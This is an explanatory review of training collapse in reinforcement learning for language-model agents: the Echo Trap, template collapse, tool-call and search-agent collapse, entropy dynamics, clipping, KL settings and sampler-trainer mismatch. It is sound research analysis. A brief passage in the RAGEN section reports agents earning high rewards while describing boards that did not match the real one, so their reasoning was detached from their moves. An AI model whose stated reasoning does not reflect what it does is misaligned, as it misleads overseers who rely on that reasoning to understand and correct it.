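The *RAGEN* experiments used four tasks. In Bandit, the agent chooses once between two options named after professions, such as Teacher and Engineer, and one option carries more risk and more reward. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a single bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In Frozen Lake, it crosses a slippery grid with holes. The fourth task is WebShop, the simulated shop. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with half a billion parameters on the first three tasks and one with 3 billion on WebShop. They tried both PPO and GRPO, with 16 rollouts from each of eight starting situations per iteration.

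On Bandit and Sokoban, performance rose and then collapsed under both algorithms, but it collapsed later under PPO. On Frozen Lake, GRPO was steadier than PPO, possibly because slipping makes it hard for PPO's second network to estimate the value of a position. Both algorithms succeeded on WebShop, where the model did fairly well from the start.

The Echo Trap appeared in Bandit, where the agent discussed what each profession suggested about risk in early rollouts but repeated stock phrasing in late ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that training amplifies shortcuts that happened to earn reward, so the policy produces more rollouts containing them, and the next update trains on those rollouts.

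They also tracked the size of the gradient, the overall change to the weights computed from a batch. In the Bandit run with PPO, the spread of rewards within groups reached its lowest point at about step 70, and the average reward peaked at about step 120. The gradient on that task spiked at about step 170, after which recovery was unlikely. In Sokoban, the spread and the average fell together near step 10, so the spread gave no advance warning.

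A falling reward spread is an ambiguous signal, because rewards also become similar when the agent has learned the task and nearly every attempt succeeds. The Bandit agent kept improving for 50 steps after its reward spread reached its lowest point. Entropy is also ambiguous. The paper's introduction lists a drop in entropy as a sign of the Echo Trap, but its detailed results link collapse to rapid rises or erratic swings in entropy.

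The main changes in the stabilized variant, StarPO-S, are that it trains only on the starting situations whose rollouts earned the most varied rewards, removes the KL penalty, and lets a token's probability rise further in one update than ordinary clipping allows. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping the most varied 75 percent of starting situations extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50 percent prevented the collapse. This filtering helped GRPO less. StarPO-S delayed or reduced collapse on every task. Removing the KL penalty raised success rates and lengthened the stable phase, so weak KL regularization is a poor explanation for these failures.

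Another experiment tested whether the agent needed its reasoning at all. The researchers trained some agents to act without writing any:

| Test | Success with reasoning | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, new professions | 100% | 81% |
| Bandit, risks reversed | 68% | 56% |
| Sokoban | 21% | 21% |
| Sokoban, new symbols | 19% | 26% |

Reasoning helped in Bandit and made little difference in ordinary Sokoban. In both, the average reasoning trace got shorter over 200 steps, falling from 66 tokens to 18 in Bandit and from 307 to 90 in Sokoban. Some agents also earned high rewards after describing a board that did not match the real one. If an agent's moves do not depend on its reasoning, the reward gives it no incentive to reason accurately, or even to reason about the puzzle.

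### Measuring template collapse

*RAGEN-2* studied that last possibility, template collapse. No one can calculate the entropy H(Z | X) or the mutual information I(X; Z) exactly for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate them from the rollouts in each training batch. They calculate the probability that the policy assigns to a reasoning trace given each input in the batch. A trace that depends on its input should be much more probable given that input than given the others.

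In the earlier example, each of two mazes had its own two phrases. Each phrase has a probability of 0.5 in its own maze and 0.25 on average across both, so the estimate is log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. Now suppose the phrases begin to leak between mazes, and the agent uses each of a maze's original phrases 40 percent of the time and each of the other two 10 percent. A phrase then scores log₂(0.4/0.25) = 0.68 bits in its original maze and log₂(0.1/0.25) = −1.32 bits in the other. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.28 bits. Finally, the agent settles on the same two phrases for both mazes.

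| Stage | Entropy given the maze | Mutual information | Traces matched to the right maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate phrases | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 100% |
| Leaking phrases | 1.72 bits | 0.28 bits | 80% |
| Same two phrases everywhere | 1.00 bits | 0 bits | 50%, by chance |

Entropy rises and then returns to exactly its starting value, while the traces lose their link to the maze. The last column shows retrieval accuracy, a simpler measure that the paper also uses. It is the percentage of traces for which the true input is the one that makes the trace most probable. Most of the experiments use eight inputs per batch, so random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

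The measure detects dependence on the input, not the quality of the reasoning. An agent that copied out the maze and then gave a stock plan would score well, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B for up to 400 iterations with PPO, GRPO and two GRPO variants. The seven environments included Sokoban, Frozen Lake, mathematics problems, web shopping and programming. Without filtering, retrieval accuracy fell early while entropy spiked. Some runs had low mutual information despite almost perfectly valid formatting, so checking the output format would not have revealed the problem.

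To compare mutual information and entropy as predictors of task success, the researchers varied the entropy bonus, the KL penalty and the filtering, then ranked the runs. The best mutual-information score had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. The paper concludes that entropy predicts in the wrong direction, but those values are so close to zero that entropy barely predicted success at all. A correlation of 0.39 is useful for monitoring, though it leaves most of the variation in success unexplained.

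Some runs go against the trend. In one set of Sokoban tests, the most successful run solved 45 percent of puzzles with a retrieval accuracy of 0.36, while an unfiltered run solved 17 percent with 0.54. Another run had a retrieval accuracy of 0.91 but solved only 16 percent. Evidently, an agent can play well with generic reasoning or badly with specific reasoning.

### The signal-to-noise explanation

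*RAGEN-2* blames template collapse on inputs whose rollouts all earn similar rewards. The reward's contribution to the update for an input x, which the paper calls the task gradient, has an upper limit:

size of task gradient ≤ √Var(R | x) × C

Var(R | x) is the variance of the rewards for that input, and C depends on how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to its weights. If all 16 attempts at a puzzle fail, only the KL penalty and the entropy bonus change the weights. When the researchers sorted inputs into six bins by reward variance, the task gradient grew with each higher-variance bin, while the gradient from the penalty and bonus stayed flat. The researchers argue that on low-variance inputs the penalty and bonus, which don't depend on reward, dominate and make the model's reasoning more similar across inputs.

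GRPO needs a slightly different argument, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the square root. An appendix shows that this division amplifies noise when the variance is low. In Sokoban, for example, the agent loses 0.1 per move, so an attempt that places no boxes scores −1.0 after ten moves and −0.9 after nine. In a group split evenly between these two scores, GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1. It therefore reinforces failing one move sooner as strongly as it would reinforce solving the puzzle in a group split evenly between successes and failures.

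The most direct test trained four agents on Sokoban, each using only a quarter of the inputs at every step, chosen by reward variance:

| Inputs used | Task success | Mutual-information score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 |

This supports a causal role for reward variance, but it does not establish that the penalty and the bonus erase the differences, and other parts of the paper count against that claim. The reference model's reasoning presumably responds to the input, so pulling the policy towards that model should preserve the response. Another appendix proves that a policy close enough to the reference model has nearly the same mutual information. The entropy bonus is a likelier cause, since it rewards variety within each input even when that variety is unrelated to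 the input. But the appendix also reports that mutual information stayed stable in runs with KL or entropy regularization as the intervention, while it fell sharply in the unfiltered baseline.

Some Sokoban agents did as well without reasoning, which suggests a simpler explanation. If the reward does not depend on the content of the reasoning, chance and shared weights can make the reasoning generic, just as they can spread any other habit that does not affect reward. Low reward variance would make this easier by removing what little pressure there was to keep the reasoning specific. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiments do not distinguish between them.

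### Filtering by reward variance

The remedy is to skip the uninformative inputs. At each step the software ranks inputs by the variance of their rewards and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90 percent of the summed variance. If eight inputs have variances of 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, the first three are enough because they add up to 9 out of 10. In one Sokoban experiment the filter kept an average of 3.2 of the eight inputs.

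These are the best success rates each run reached, before and after adding the filter:

| Model and algorithm | Sokoban | Frozen Lake | Mathematics | Number puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 12.9 → 28.9% | 67.0 → 77.9% | 92.6 → 93.2% | 97.9 → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1% | 70.9 → 67.9% | 91.2 → 92.4% | 95.7 → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 42.4 → 47.3% | 85.0 → 84.4% | 84.0 → 95.7% | 97.7 → 98.0% |

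The filter raised the average for every model and algorithm tested, but some individual results got worse. It helps most when a few inputs have much higher variance than the rest. In a Frozen Lake run with GRPO, where the inputs had similar variances, filtering discarded useful data and lowered performance by 5 points. It also stopped helping when the ice was so slippery that at least 80 percent of moves went in an unintended direction, because rewards then varied mainly by luck. Training steps took 26 to 41 percent less time with the filter on, because fewer rollouts entered the update.

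Success can improve even as reasoning becomes less specific. An alternative filter kept every input but used only the eight best and eight worst rollouts for each. With it, success on Sokoban rose from 12.9 to 16.8 percent while the mutual-information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

### Structural collapse in tool calls

In template collapse the agent still writes usable text, but Hao and colleagues studied what happens when it no longer does. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B on 300 questions from BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model calls several tools over a conversation. A third of the questions lacked a needed function, and another third lacked a needed parameter. A rollout earned a reward of 1 only if its calls left the simulated system in the right state and followed the required path.

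They sorted the outputs into four states: healthy tool calls, healthy responses in ordinary sentences, polluted outputs and collapsed outputs. In a polluted output, pieces of the tool format appear in the wrong place. One example begins "The result is" and then switches to an opening tool tag, an end-of-message marker and a closing tag. A collapsed output is an empty call, usually an opening tool tag followed immediately by the end-of-message marker.

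Under GRPO training, Qwen2.5 first produced healthy outputs, then polluted replies, and finally empty calls. Hao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had raised the probability of the format's control tokens too far.

The rewards suggest why the agent did not recover. Before training, Qwen2.5 solved 3.5 percent of the test questions. At that rate, at least three quarters of groups of eight fail completely and provide no signal. Once every output is an empty call, every group fails. The only remaining force is then the KL penalty, whose coefficient was 0.0001, a tenth of the one in *DeepSeek-R1*. This explains how a collapse persists, but not why the empty call became common. The researchers counted control tokens as they spread, but did not test whether protecting those tokens from the update would have prevented the collapse.

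They have better evidence that the agent could still use tools. They tested the trained models on ACEBench, which has different tools, first in Qwen's usual tool format and then in ACEBench's own:

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | BFCL-V3 | New tools, usual format | New tools, new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 31.6% | 26.0% |
| GRPO | 0% | 0% | 24.8% |
| SFT | 16.8% | 24.1% | 0% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 17.3% | 6.5% | 0% |
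| GRPO interleaved with SFT on failed questions | 20.0% | 21.6% | 8.8% |
| The same, plus written reflections | 25.8% | 25.8% | 12.0% |

The collapsed model scored zero in the format it had trained on but almost matched the untrained model in the new format. Its weights were the same in both tests, so the failure was tied to the format. This conclusion holds only for simple calls. Even the untrained model scored zero on the multi-turn questions in the new format, so the test could not show whether the collapsed model had kept any multi-turn skill.

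Interleaving GRPO with SFT worked best on the original benchmark. After a period of GRPO, the researchers fine-tuned the model on correct solutions to the questions on which every rollout had failed. In the strongest version, the agent also trained on another language model's analysis of what had gone wrong. But both interleaved models did worse than the untrained one on new tools, and much worse when the format was also new (last two columns). SFT had taught them the training format so thoroughly that they lost much of their ability to use another.

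With Qwen3, SFT followed by GRPO ended at zero, although the model had done much better partway through training. Interleaving the two on failed questions reached 23.3 percent. Hao and colleagues trace the late collapse to a formatting mismatch. Their SFT examples began directly with the tool call, but the reinforcement learning prompts inserted an empty reasoning block first.

### Search agents and penalties on good searches

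Search-R1 is a training recipe in which a model looks up Wikipedia passages before answering a question. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, used it to train four Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, some of them instruction-tuned. All four collapsed within 300 steps of ordinary GRPO, despite a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001.

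The researchers tracked the probability the policy assigned to its own correct rollouts. Since these rollouts have a positive advantage, training should make them more likely. In the run they describe most closely, the probability stayed flat at first. It fell slowly from about step 60 to step 120, even as the reward rose, then dropped sharply while entropy and the gradient surged. The researchers call the failure of correct rollouts to become more likely "lazy likelihood displacement", and the acceleration of this failure a "death spiral".

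The proposed cause of collapse is that GRPO penalizes good searches in failed rollouts, such as when an agent looks up the right page and then misreads it. By step 140, about 60 percent of failed rollouts began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a successful one.

The penalties and rewards for such a search need not cancel when the probabilities differ, though they did cancel for the phrase that appeared in all eight rollouts. Suppose the word "capital" appears in the first search of one successful and one failed rollout, with advantages of +1 and −1, and only one other word was possible in each place. The policy gave "capital" a probability of 0.9 in the successful rollout and 0.5 in the failed one. The force of an update on a word is proportional to one minus its probability, so the success pushes the word up with a force of 0.1 and the failure pushes it down with a force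 of 0.5. If the network represents the two contexts almost identically, both forces act on the word in both places, and it becomes less likely even in the successful rollout.

Deng and colleagues prove a general version of this, showing that correct actions lose probability when failed rollouts are improbable and have internal representations similar to those of successful ones. Their measurements fit this result, with failed rollouts consistently less probable than successful ones after step 80. They also applied a single GRPO update, for one question at a time, to copies of the model from different stages of training. For copies from between steps 120 and 140, the update made the correct answers less likely for more than half of the questions. The first search lost probability fastest, and the agent eventually began to fill it with random, meaningless tokens.

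Their remedy adds a penalty whenever an update lowers the total probability of an action in a rollout with a zero or positive advantage. The penalty applies only to the tokens that became less likely. A weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, and with a weight of 0.2 training remained stable. The average score over seven question sets rose from 35 to 48 percent for the 7-billion-parameter base model, and from 34 to 44 percent for the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model. The lower scores come from ordinary GRPO's best checkpoint before the collapse, which favors GRPO in the comparison.

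The remedy's success is weaker evidence for the mechanism than the single-update test is. A penalty on lost probability restrains the policy in general, so it might also prevent collapses with other causes.

### Code agents and void turns

Agents that write code can break down after reading a tool's output. In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. Training went smoothly when the model was limited to one turn, but with several turns the gradient spiked repeatedly and performance collapsed.

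They traced the token probabilities through one failed rollout. The agent's first turn consisted of high-probability tokens, but the interpreter's output contained sequences that were extremely improbable as a continuation of the text. In turns 2 and 3, improbable stretches appeared in the agent's own writing, and by turn 4 it was writing nonsense. This happens because unfamiliar input makes the model's next choices less certain, so random sampling picks unlikely tokens more often. These tokens become part of the next turn's input, making it even less familiar. Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern in search, where the agent's text became less probable with each round of tool use.

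Improbable tokens can also cause very large updates. For a single token, the size of the gradient is proportional to

r × |A| × √(1 − 2p + Σ pⱼ²)

Here p is the probability of the token the policy wrote, the sum runs over all possible tokens, A is the advantage, and r is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. If there are two possible tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the square root is 0.014 when the policy wrote the likely one and 1.4 when it wrote the unlikely one.

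The ratio r can add to this, because GRPO's clipping does not cap r from above when the advantage is negative. A token whose probability starts at 0.5 can reach at most r = 2, but one that starts at 0.0001 reaches r = 10 if updates from other rollouts raise its probability to only 0.001.

Xue and colleagues needed a practical way to find the damaged rollouts. They define a void turn as one that contains neither a complete block of code nor a final answer, for instance because the agent repeated itself or ended its message too early. SimpleTIR excludes any rollout with a void turn from the update. These are the best scores of the 7-billion-parameter model within 1,000 update steps, on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and MATH500:

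| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multi-turn training | 20.8% | 73.1% |
| Ignoring the least probable tokens | 23.3% | 72.8% |
| Ignoring tokens with the highest r | 26.3% | 75.0% |
| Stopping at a void turn but still training on the rollout | 26.1% | 77.3% |
| Excluding rollouts with void turns | 50.5% | 88.4% |

On AIME, ordinary multi-turn training did slightly worse than a model trained without tools, which scored 22.1 percent. In the middle rows, ignoring improbable tokens did not solve most of the problem, which suggests that huge gradients are not the only way those tokens do damage. Xue and colleagues say the cut-offs are hard to tune, but they also point to credit assignment. A rollout that ends in nonsense usually fails, and GRPO then penalizes its sound early turns too. Excluding the whole rollout removes that penalty, whereas ignoring single tokens leaves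 most of it in place.

### How the mechanisms compare

| Failure | Early sign | Text after the breakdown | Entropy | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo Trap | Rewards within groups become alike | Repeated phrases | Falls or swings | Training amplifies a shortcut |
| Template collapse | Reasoning depends less on the input | Fluent and generic | Steady or high | Too little difference in reward |
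| Structural collapse | Stray tags in replies | Empty tool calls | Not reported | Control tokens become too likely |
| Search collapse | Correct rollouts become less likely | Random tokens | Surges | Penalties on good searches in failed rollouts |
| Collapse in code agents | Improbable tokens after tool output | Nonsense | Not reported | Unfamiliar tool output, then large updates |

The search and code results are the most similar. Both involve improbable text in failed rollouts, and in both, training improved when the researchers limited the harm those rollouts could do. In the code example, the nonsense follows several rounds of tool output, but in the search runs it reached even the first search, which the agent writes before seeing any results. Tool output cannot have confused the agent at that point, so the damage must have come through the weights. Methods that assign credit turn by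 turn address this directly, and Deng and colleagues say earlier explanations of the collapse did not account for PPO's greater stability.

Control tokens are probably not a general cause of collapse. Xue and colleagues avoided the usual chat markers and introduced tool results with a plain phrase, but multi-turn training still collapsed without their filter. Special tags may instead determine what the broken output looks like.

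Template collapse seems to be a separate problem. It does not require improbable text or exploding gradients, and the agent can keep earning rewards for some time. The Echo Trap has features of both groups, since it starts with repetitive but readable reasoning and can end with a gradient spike. The filters in *RAGEN* and *RAGEN-2* rank inputs by reward variance, so they would not necessarily remove a badly damaged rollout. If half the attempts at a problem succeed and the other half end in nonsense, the variance is at its maximum and the filter keeps them all.

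The evidence comes from small models, and some of it from toy tasks. *RAGEN* showed the Echo Trap in models with half a billion parameters playing simple games, and its larger model did not collapse on WebShop. The detailed tests of template collapse used a 3-billion-parameter model, mostly on Sokoban, although filtering also helped models with 7 billion parameters and, in one Sokoban test, 14 billion. The evidence for structural collapse comes from two models with under 2 billion parameters, trained on 300 questions. The search experiments used real questions and a real encyclopedia, but their models had at most 7 billion parameters and training was limited to three turns. Xue and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model successfully with their filter, but they compared filtered and unfiltered training only on the 7-billion-parameter model.

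## Training ablations: entropy, KL settings and numerical mismatch

Entropy fell in some of the agents' breakdowns and surged in others. To find out why, researchers have varied one part of the training recipe at a time on simpler tasks, mostly single-turn mathematics problems. They have also found a cause outside the recipe, in rounding differences between two programs that should compute the same probabilities.

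### How entropy collapses

Suppose the next word is either "so", with probability 0.8, or "wait", with probability 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. If "so" always leads to success and "wait" always to failure, the average reward is 0.8. If we don't divide by the standard deviation, the advantage is +0.2 for "so" and −0.8 for "wait". With the plain policy-gradient step from the three-text example and a step size of 1, the score of "so" rises by 0.16 and that of "wait" falls by 0.16. The probability of "so" rises to 0.85 and entropy falls to 0.62 bits. If "wait" is the word that succeeds instead, the same calculation lowers the probability of "so" to 0.74 and raises entropy to 0.82 bits.

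Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive the general rule. For a policy that stores a separate score for every option, one step changes the entropy by approximately

ΔH ≈ −η × Cov(log π, π × A)

where π is an option's probability, A its advantage and η the learning rate. The covariance is positive when the likely options are also the better ones. That is the usual case, because a competent model's favourite continuation succeeds more often than its alternatives. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the covariance stayed positive throughout training and closely followed the rate at which entropy fell. A few tokens dominate the effect. At the first training step, the top 0.02 percent of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, against 0.003 for all tokens.

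As entropy falls, the policy explores less. A solution method that the policy chooses 10 percent of the time appears in 57 percent of groups of eight rollouts. At 1 percent it appears in 8 percent of groups, and at 0.1 percent in fewer than one in a hundred. A method that never appears cannot earn reward, so training cannot bring it back. The remaining rollouts grow more alike. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) notes that their advantages then become less useful for telling better rollouts from worse ones, and training stalls.

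*UloRL* (2025) tested this mechanism directly by excluding tokens from the update if they were in correct answers and the policy already gave them a probability of at least 99 percent. In all three models tested, entropy fell when training used every token and rose when it excluded these. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, also trace the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. They add that the collapse leaves a model overconfident. After GRPO, their model gave higher probabilities to both its right and wrong answers, and the gap between the two narrowed.

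### The relation between reward and entropy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73 percent of the fall in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. A single formula fitted the runs:

R = −a × e^H + b

Here R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is entropy measured with natural logarithms, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. Accuracy cannot exceed b − a, its value when entropy is zero. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for example, accuracy is 16 percent at an entropy of 1, 37 percent at 0.5, 48 percent at 0.1 and 50 percent at zero. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

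That forecast is useful, but it doesn't show that a model must give up entropy to gain accuracy. Both quantities change quickly at first, then level off, so a curve with two free constants could link them even if neither affected the other. Jin and colleagues tested this by adding an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped, recovered and then hovered around that level, yet the model kept improving on AIME 2024 and finished ahead of the run in which entropy collapsed. The correlation between entropy and test scores also ranged from −0.89 on a programming benchmark to +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark.

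Cui and colleagues say their formula may not be universal, and they saw no relation between entropy and accuracy once they intervened. The covariance mechanism has therefore held up better than the formula, which describes runs where entropy falls without intervention.

### When entropy explodes

An entropy bonus, the standard remedy for entropy collapse, can turn a model's output into nonsense. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a bonus coefficient of 0.005, and entropy exploded at step 40. By then the probabilities for the first token were nearly uniform over the vocabulary, and the solutions had become largely meaningless strings of tokens. Entropy did not explode with a coefficient of 0.001.

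This happens easily because the vocabulary is so large. An even choice between two sensible words has an entropy of 1 bit. Moving just 1 percent of the probability onto 100,000 meaningless tokens, spread evenly, adds 0.24 bits, almost as much as the 0.28 bits gained by shifting a choice between two sensible words from 80–20 to 50–50. The bonus therefore rewards a small leak into nonsense nearly as strongly as real exploration, and a growing leak can add far more entropy than the two-word choice can. At 1 percent per token, a 500-token solution would contain about five stray tokens. Each makes the next choice less certain, much as unfamiliar tool output did in the code agents.

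The safe entropy coefficient depends on the model and the training data. In the experiments by Cui and colleagues, 0.001 had little effect, 0.005 kept entropy steady and 0.01 made it explode. The same 0.005 had ruined a different model. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model of that name, reports that with the same coefficient, a 3-billion-parameter model's entropy fell when it trained on mathematics alone and exploded when it trained on mathematics mixed with programming.

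Even when the entropy bonus does no harm, it helps little. In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, it raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 44.2 to 44.5 percent. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) attributes such results to the huge number of possible responses, few of which are good. Jiang and colleagues calculate the bonus only over plausible tokens, apply it only at the most uncertain positions in each solution, and penalize departures from the initial entropy in either direction. Their modified method raised the average to 46.1 percent.

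### Clipping limits

Clipping offers another way to control entropy. Under the usual limit of 20 percent, a token at 0.90 would have to pass 1.08 to be clipped. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the upper limit affects only less likely tokens. DAPO, the GRPO variant that Sullivan and Koller used, raises the upper limit to 28 percent. If every batch moved a rewarded token up to the limit, its probability would climb from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22.

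Jin and colleagues varied both limits on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Raising the upper limit to 28 percent prevented the collapse and increased entropy. Loosening the lower limit to 28 percent let unlikely tokens in failed rollouts lose probability faster and produced the worst collapse. Tightening it to 12 percent made the collapse milder. Making several updates per batch amplified the trend set by the limits, but added less than one point to average test accuracy on mathematics. *Magistral* also found the higher upper limit more dependable than the bonus, since it kept entropy up on mathematics and let it fall on the mixed data.

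Cui and colleagues found the higher limit less reliable. It helped early on, but training gradually became unstable and accuracy declined. They propose two more selective methods. Clip-Cov leaves 0.02 percent of tokens out of the update, chosen at random from those with high covariance. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the 0.02 to 0.2 percent of tokens with the highest covariance. Jiang and colleagues later tested both against their own method:

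| Average score on mathematics | Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | Jiang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.6 | 45.8 | 44.2 |
| Upper limit of 28 percent | 38.8 | 47.2 | – |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 43.0 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 44.5 |

The first two columns use the same seven benchmarks and a GRPO baseline, while the last uses five benchmarks and a variant of GRPO as its baseline. In the last column, the selective methods have almost no advantage, and Clip-Cov does worse than no intervention. These methods control entropy but do not reliably improve accuracy. Verma (2026) gives similar evidence on stability in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30 and exploded in later versions. Raising the clipping limit was not enough to fix it.

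### KL coefficient, reference and estimator

Cui and colleagues also varied the strength of a KL penalty towards the starting model. The penalty kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy, and they list DAPO among the recent recipes that omit such regularization. The effect on accuracy evidently depends on the recipe, since *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, October 2026) reports no such loss. Averaged over four benchmarks, GRPO with a KL penalty scored 31.5 percent on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 31.4 percent without it, and 52.0 percent on a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 51.0 percent without it.

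The choice of reference policy for a KL penalty may matter as much as the coefficient. KL-Cov measures divergence from the policy that generated the current rollouts, so it slows change at a few tokens without keeping the model close to its initial policy. Magistral tested a compromise, using a moving average of the weights during training as the reference, but found it simpler to adjust the upper clipping limit by hand.

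Trainers must also choose how to use sampled tokens to estimate the KL divergence. If r is a token's new probability divided by its old one, one common estimator, K1, is −log r, and another, K3, is (r − 1) − log r. If one token's probability doubles and another's halves, K1 gives −0.69 and +0.69, which add up to zero. A monitor based on K1 can therefore show no change while the probabilities of many tokens move in opposite directions. K3 is never negative, so its values for the same two tokens, 0.31 and 0.19, don't cancel.

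### Collapse onto one strategy

Huang and colleagues studied runs in which accuracy rose for a long time and then dropped sharply. They saw this in Qwen and Phi models under GRPO, DAPO and another variant, GSPO. Neither a KL penalty nor one based on the related Jensen–Shannon divergence prevented the drop.

Their explanation relies on grouping rollouts into strategies by how they respond to training. Two rollouts belong to the same strategy if an update that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely, and if both respond similarly to updates from all other rollouts. On MATH500, these groups largely matched recognizable solution methods. One theorem states that, under certain conditions, training concentrates nearly all the probability for each problem on a single strategy. Another gives a minimum number of usable strategies needed for a given accuracy. Huang and colleagues conclude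 that training eventually leaves fewer usable strategies than this minimum, and that accuracy then collapses.

The two theorems only loosely support the conclusion of a collapse, because the minimum number of strategies holds only up to an unspecified constant. Without the constant, 43 percent accuracy on a test of 30 problems with four strategies each would require about 17 strategies. If strategies for different problems count separately, a model that kept just one per problem would still have 30, more than the minimum.

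The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. In Mesh Learning, the remedy that Huang and colleagues propose, another language model writes four short hints for each training problem, each naming a different method. The policy attempts the problem under each hint, and a balancing term holds back strategies that are growing faster than the others. The hints alone could have improved the results, so the researchers also ran GRPO with hints but no balancing:

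| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2026 | MATH500 | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.3% | 81.6% | 38.9% |
| GRPO with hints | 43.3% | 81.6% | 37.8% |
| Hints and balancing | 56.7% | 86.8% | 47.9% |

Balancing accounts for the whole improvement, and the balanced runs did not collapse. The AIME gain is 16 more correct answers out of 120 attempts, but Phi-4-mini-reasoning improved similarly, from 25.0 percent with the best baseline to 33.3 percent with balancing.

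Huang and colleagues also propose a warning signal that compares the rollouts in a group by their gradients with respect to the model's output scores. It is the squared length of the gradients' sum divided by the sum of their squared lengths. Two gradients at right angles give 1, and two identical ones give 2. Under GRPO, the signal crossed its alarm level of 1.013 early in training, well before accuracy fell. This leaves time to act, but such an early alarm doesn't indicate much about when the collapse will happen.

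*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* studies a narrower problem. When a task has several right answers, training can make the most common one even more common, as in the three-text example. In one test, 35 paths through a grid led to outcome A and 7 led to outcome B, and both outcomes earned the same reward. The policy found both early on, but under GRPO it eventually chose A nearly every time.

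The paper's remedy of dividing each reward by the answer's probability, called inverse probability scaling, estimates that probability from the answer's frequency in the group. Suppose all eight rollouts are right, six with answer A and two with answer B. GRPO would make no update. After scaling, each A earns 1.33 and each B earns 4, which gives advantages of −0.58 and +1.73, so the rarer answer gains. On three sets of puzzles with many valid solutions, a language model trained this way found far more of them:

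| Share of valid solutions found | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean programs | 10% | 61% |

The method would have no effect on ordinary mathematics problems. If a problem has one right answer, the method multiplies the reward of every correct rollout by the same number, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels that factor. The method also counts two differently worded solutions with the same answer as one outcome, so the scaling cannot preserve variety in how a model writes.

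### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Some collapses come from numerical mismatch rather than from the reward, the grader or any penalty. Training systems usually generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and compute updates with another. Both load the same weights, but they do the arithmetic in a different order, and rounding makes the order matter. For example, BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, cannot represent 257 and rounds it to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two ones first and then adding 256 gives 258. Across dozens of layers, such discrepancies lead the two programs to compute slightly different token probabilities, a problem known as training-inference mismatch.

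The differences are tiny for most tokens but can compound. If the trainer's probability is 0.1 percent higher at every token, the two programs' probabilities for an 8,000-token text differ by a factor of about 3,000. If it is randomly higher or lower by that amount, the typical factor is only about 1.09. Occasional large disagreements do more damage. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", the sampler's most likely next word was "that", while the trainer gave a 56 percent probability to a colon and a line break.

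To isolate the effect, the researchers built VeXact, a sampler that reproduces the trainer's arithmetic exactly. They compared it with vLLM, a widely used sampler, and kept the rest of the recipe the same. In a run with Qwen3-30B-A3B, performance under vLLM declined after step 280, and the score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.29 to 0.07. With VeXact it reached 0.53. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, which needs the old probability of each token for clipping. That number can come from the sampler's records or from a recalculation by the trainer:

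| Sampler and source of the old probabilities | Reward during training |
|---|---|
| VeXact | Stayed around 0.93 |
| vLLM, recalculated by the trainer | Fell from 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650, partly recovered, then dropped to almost zero after step 1,665 |
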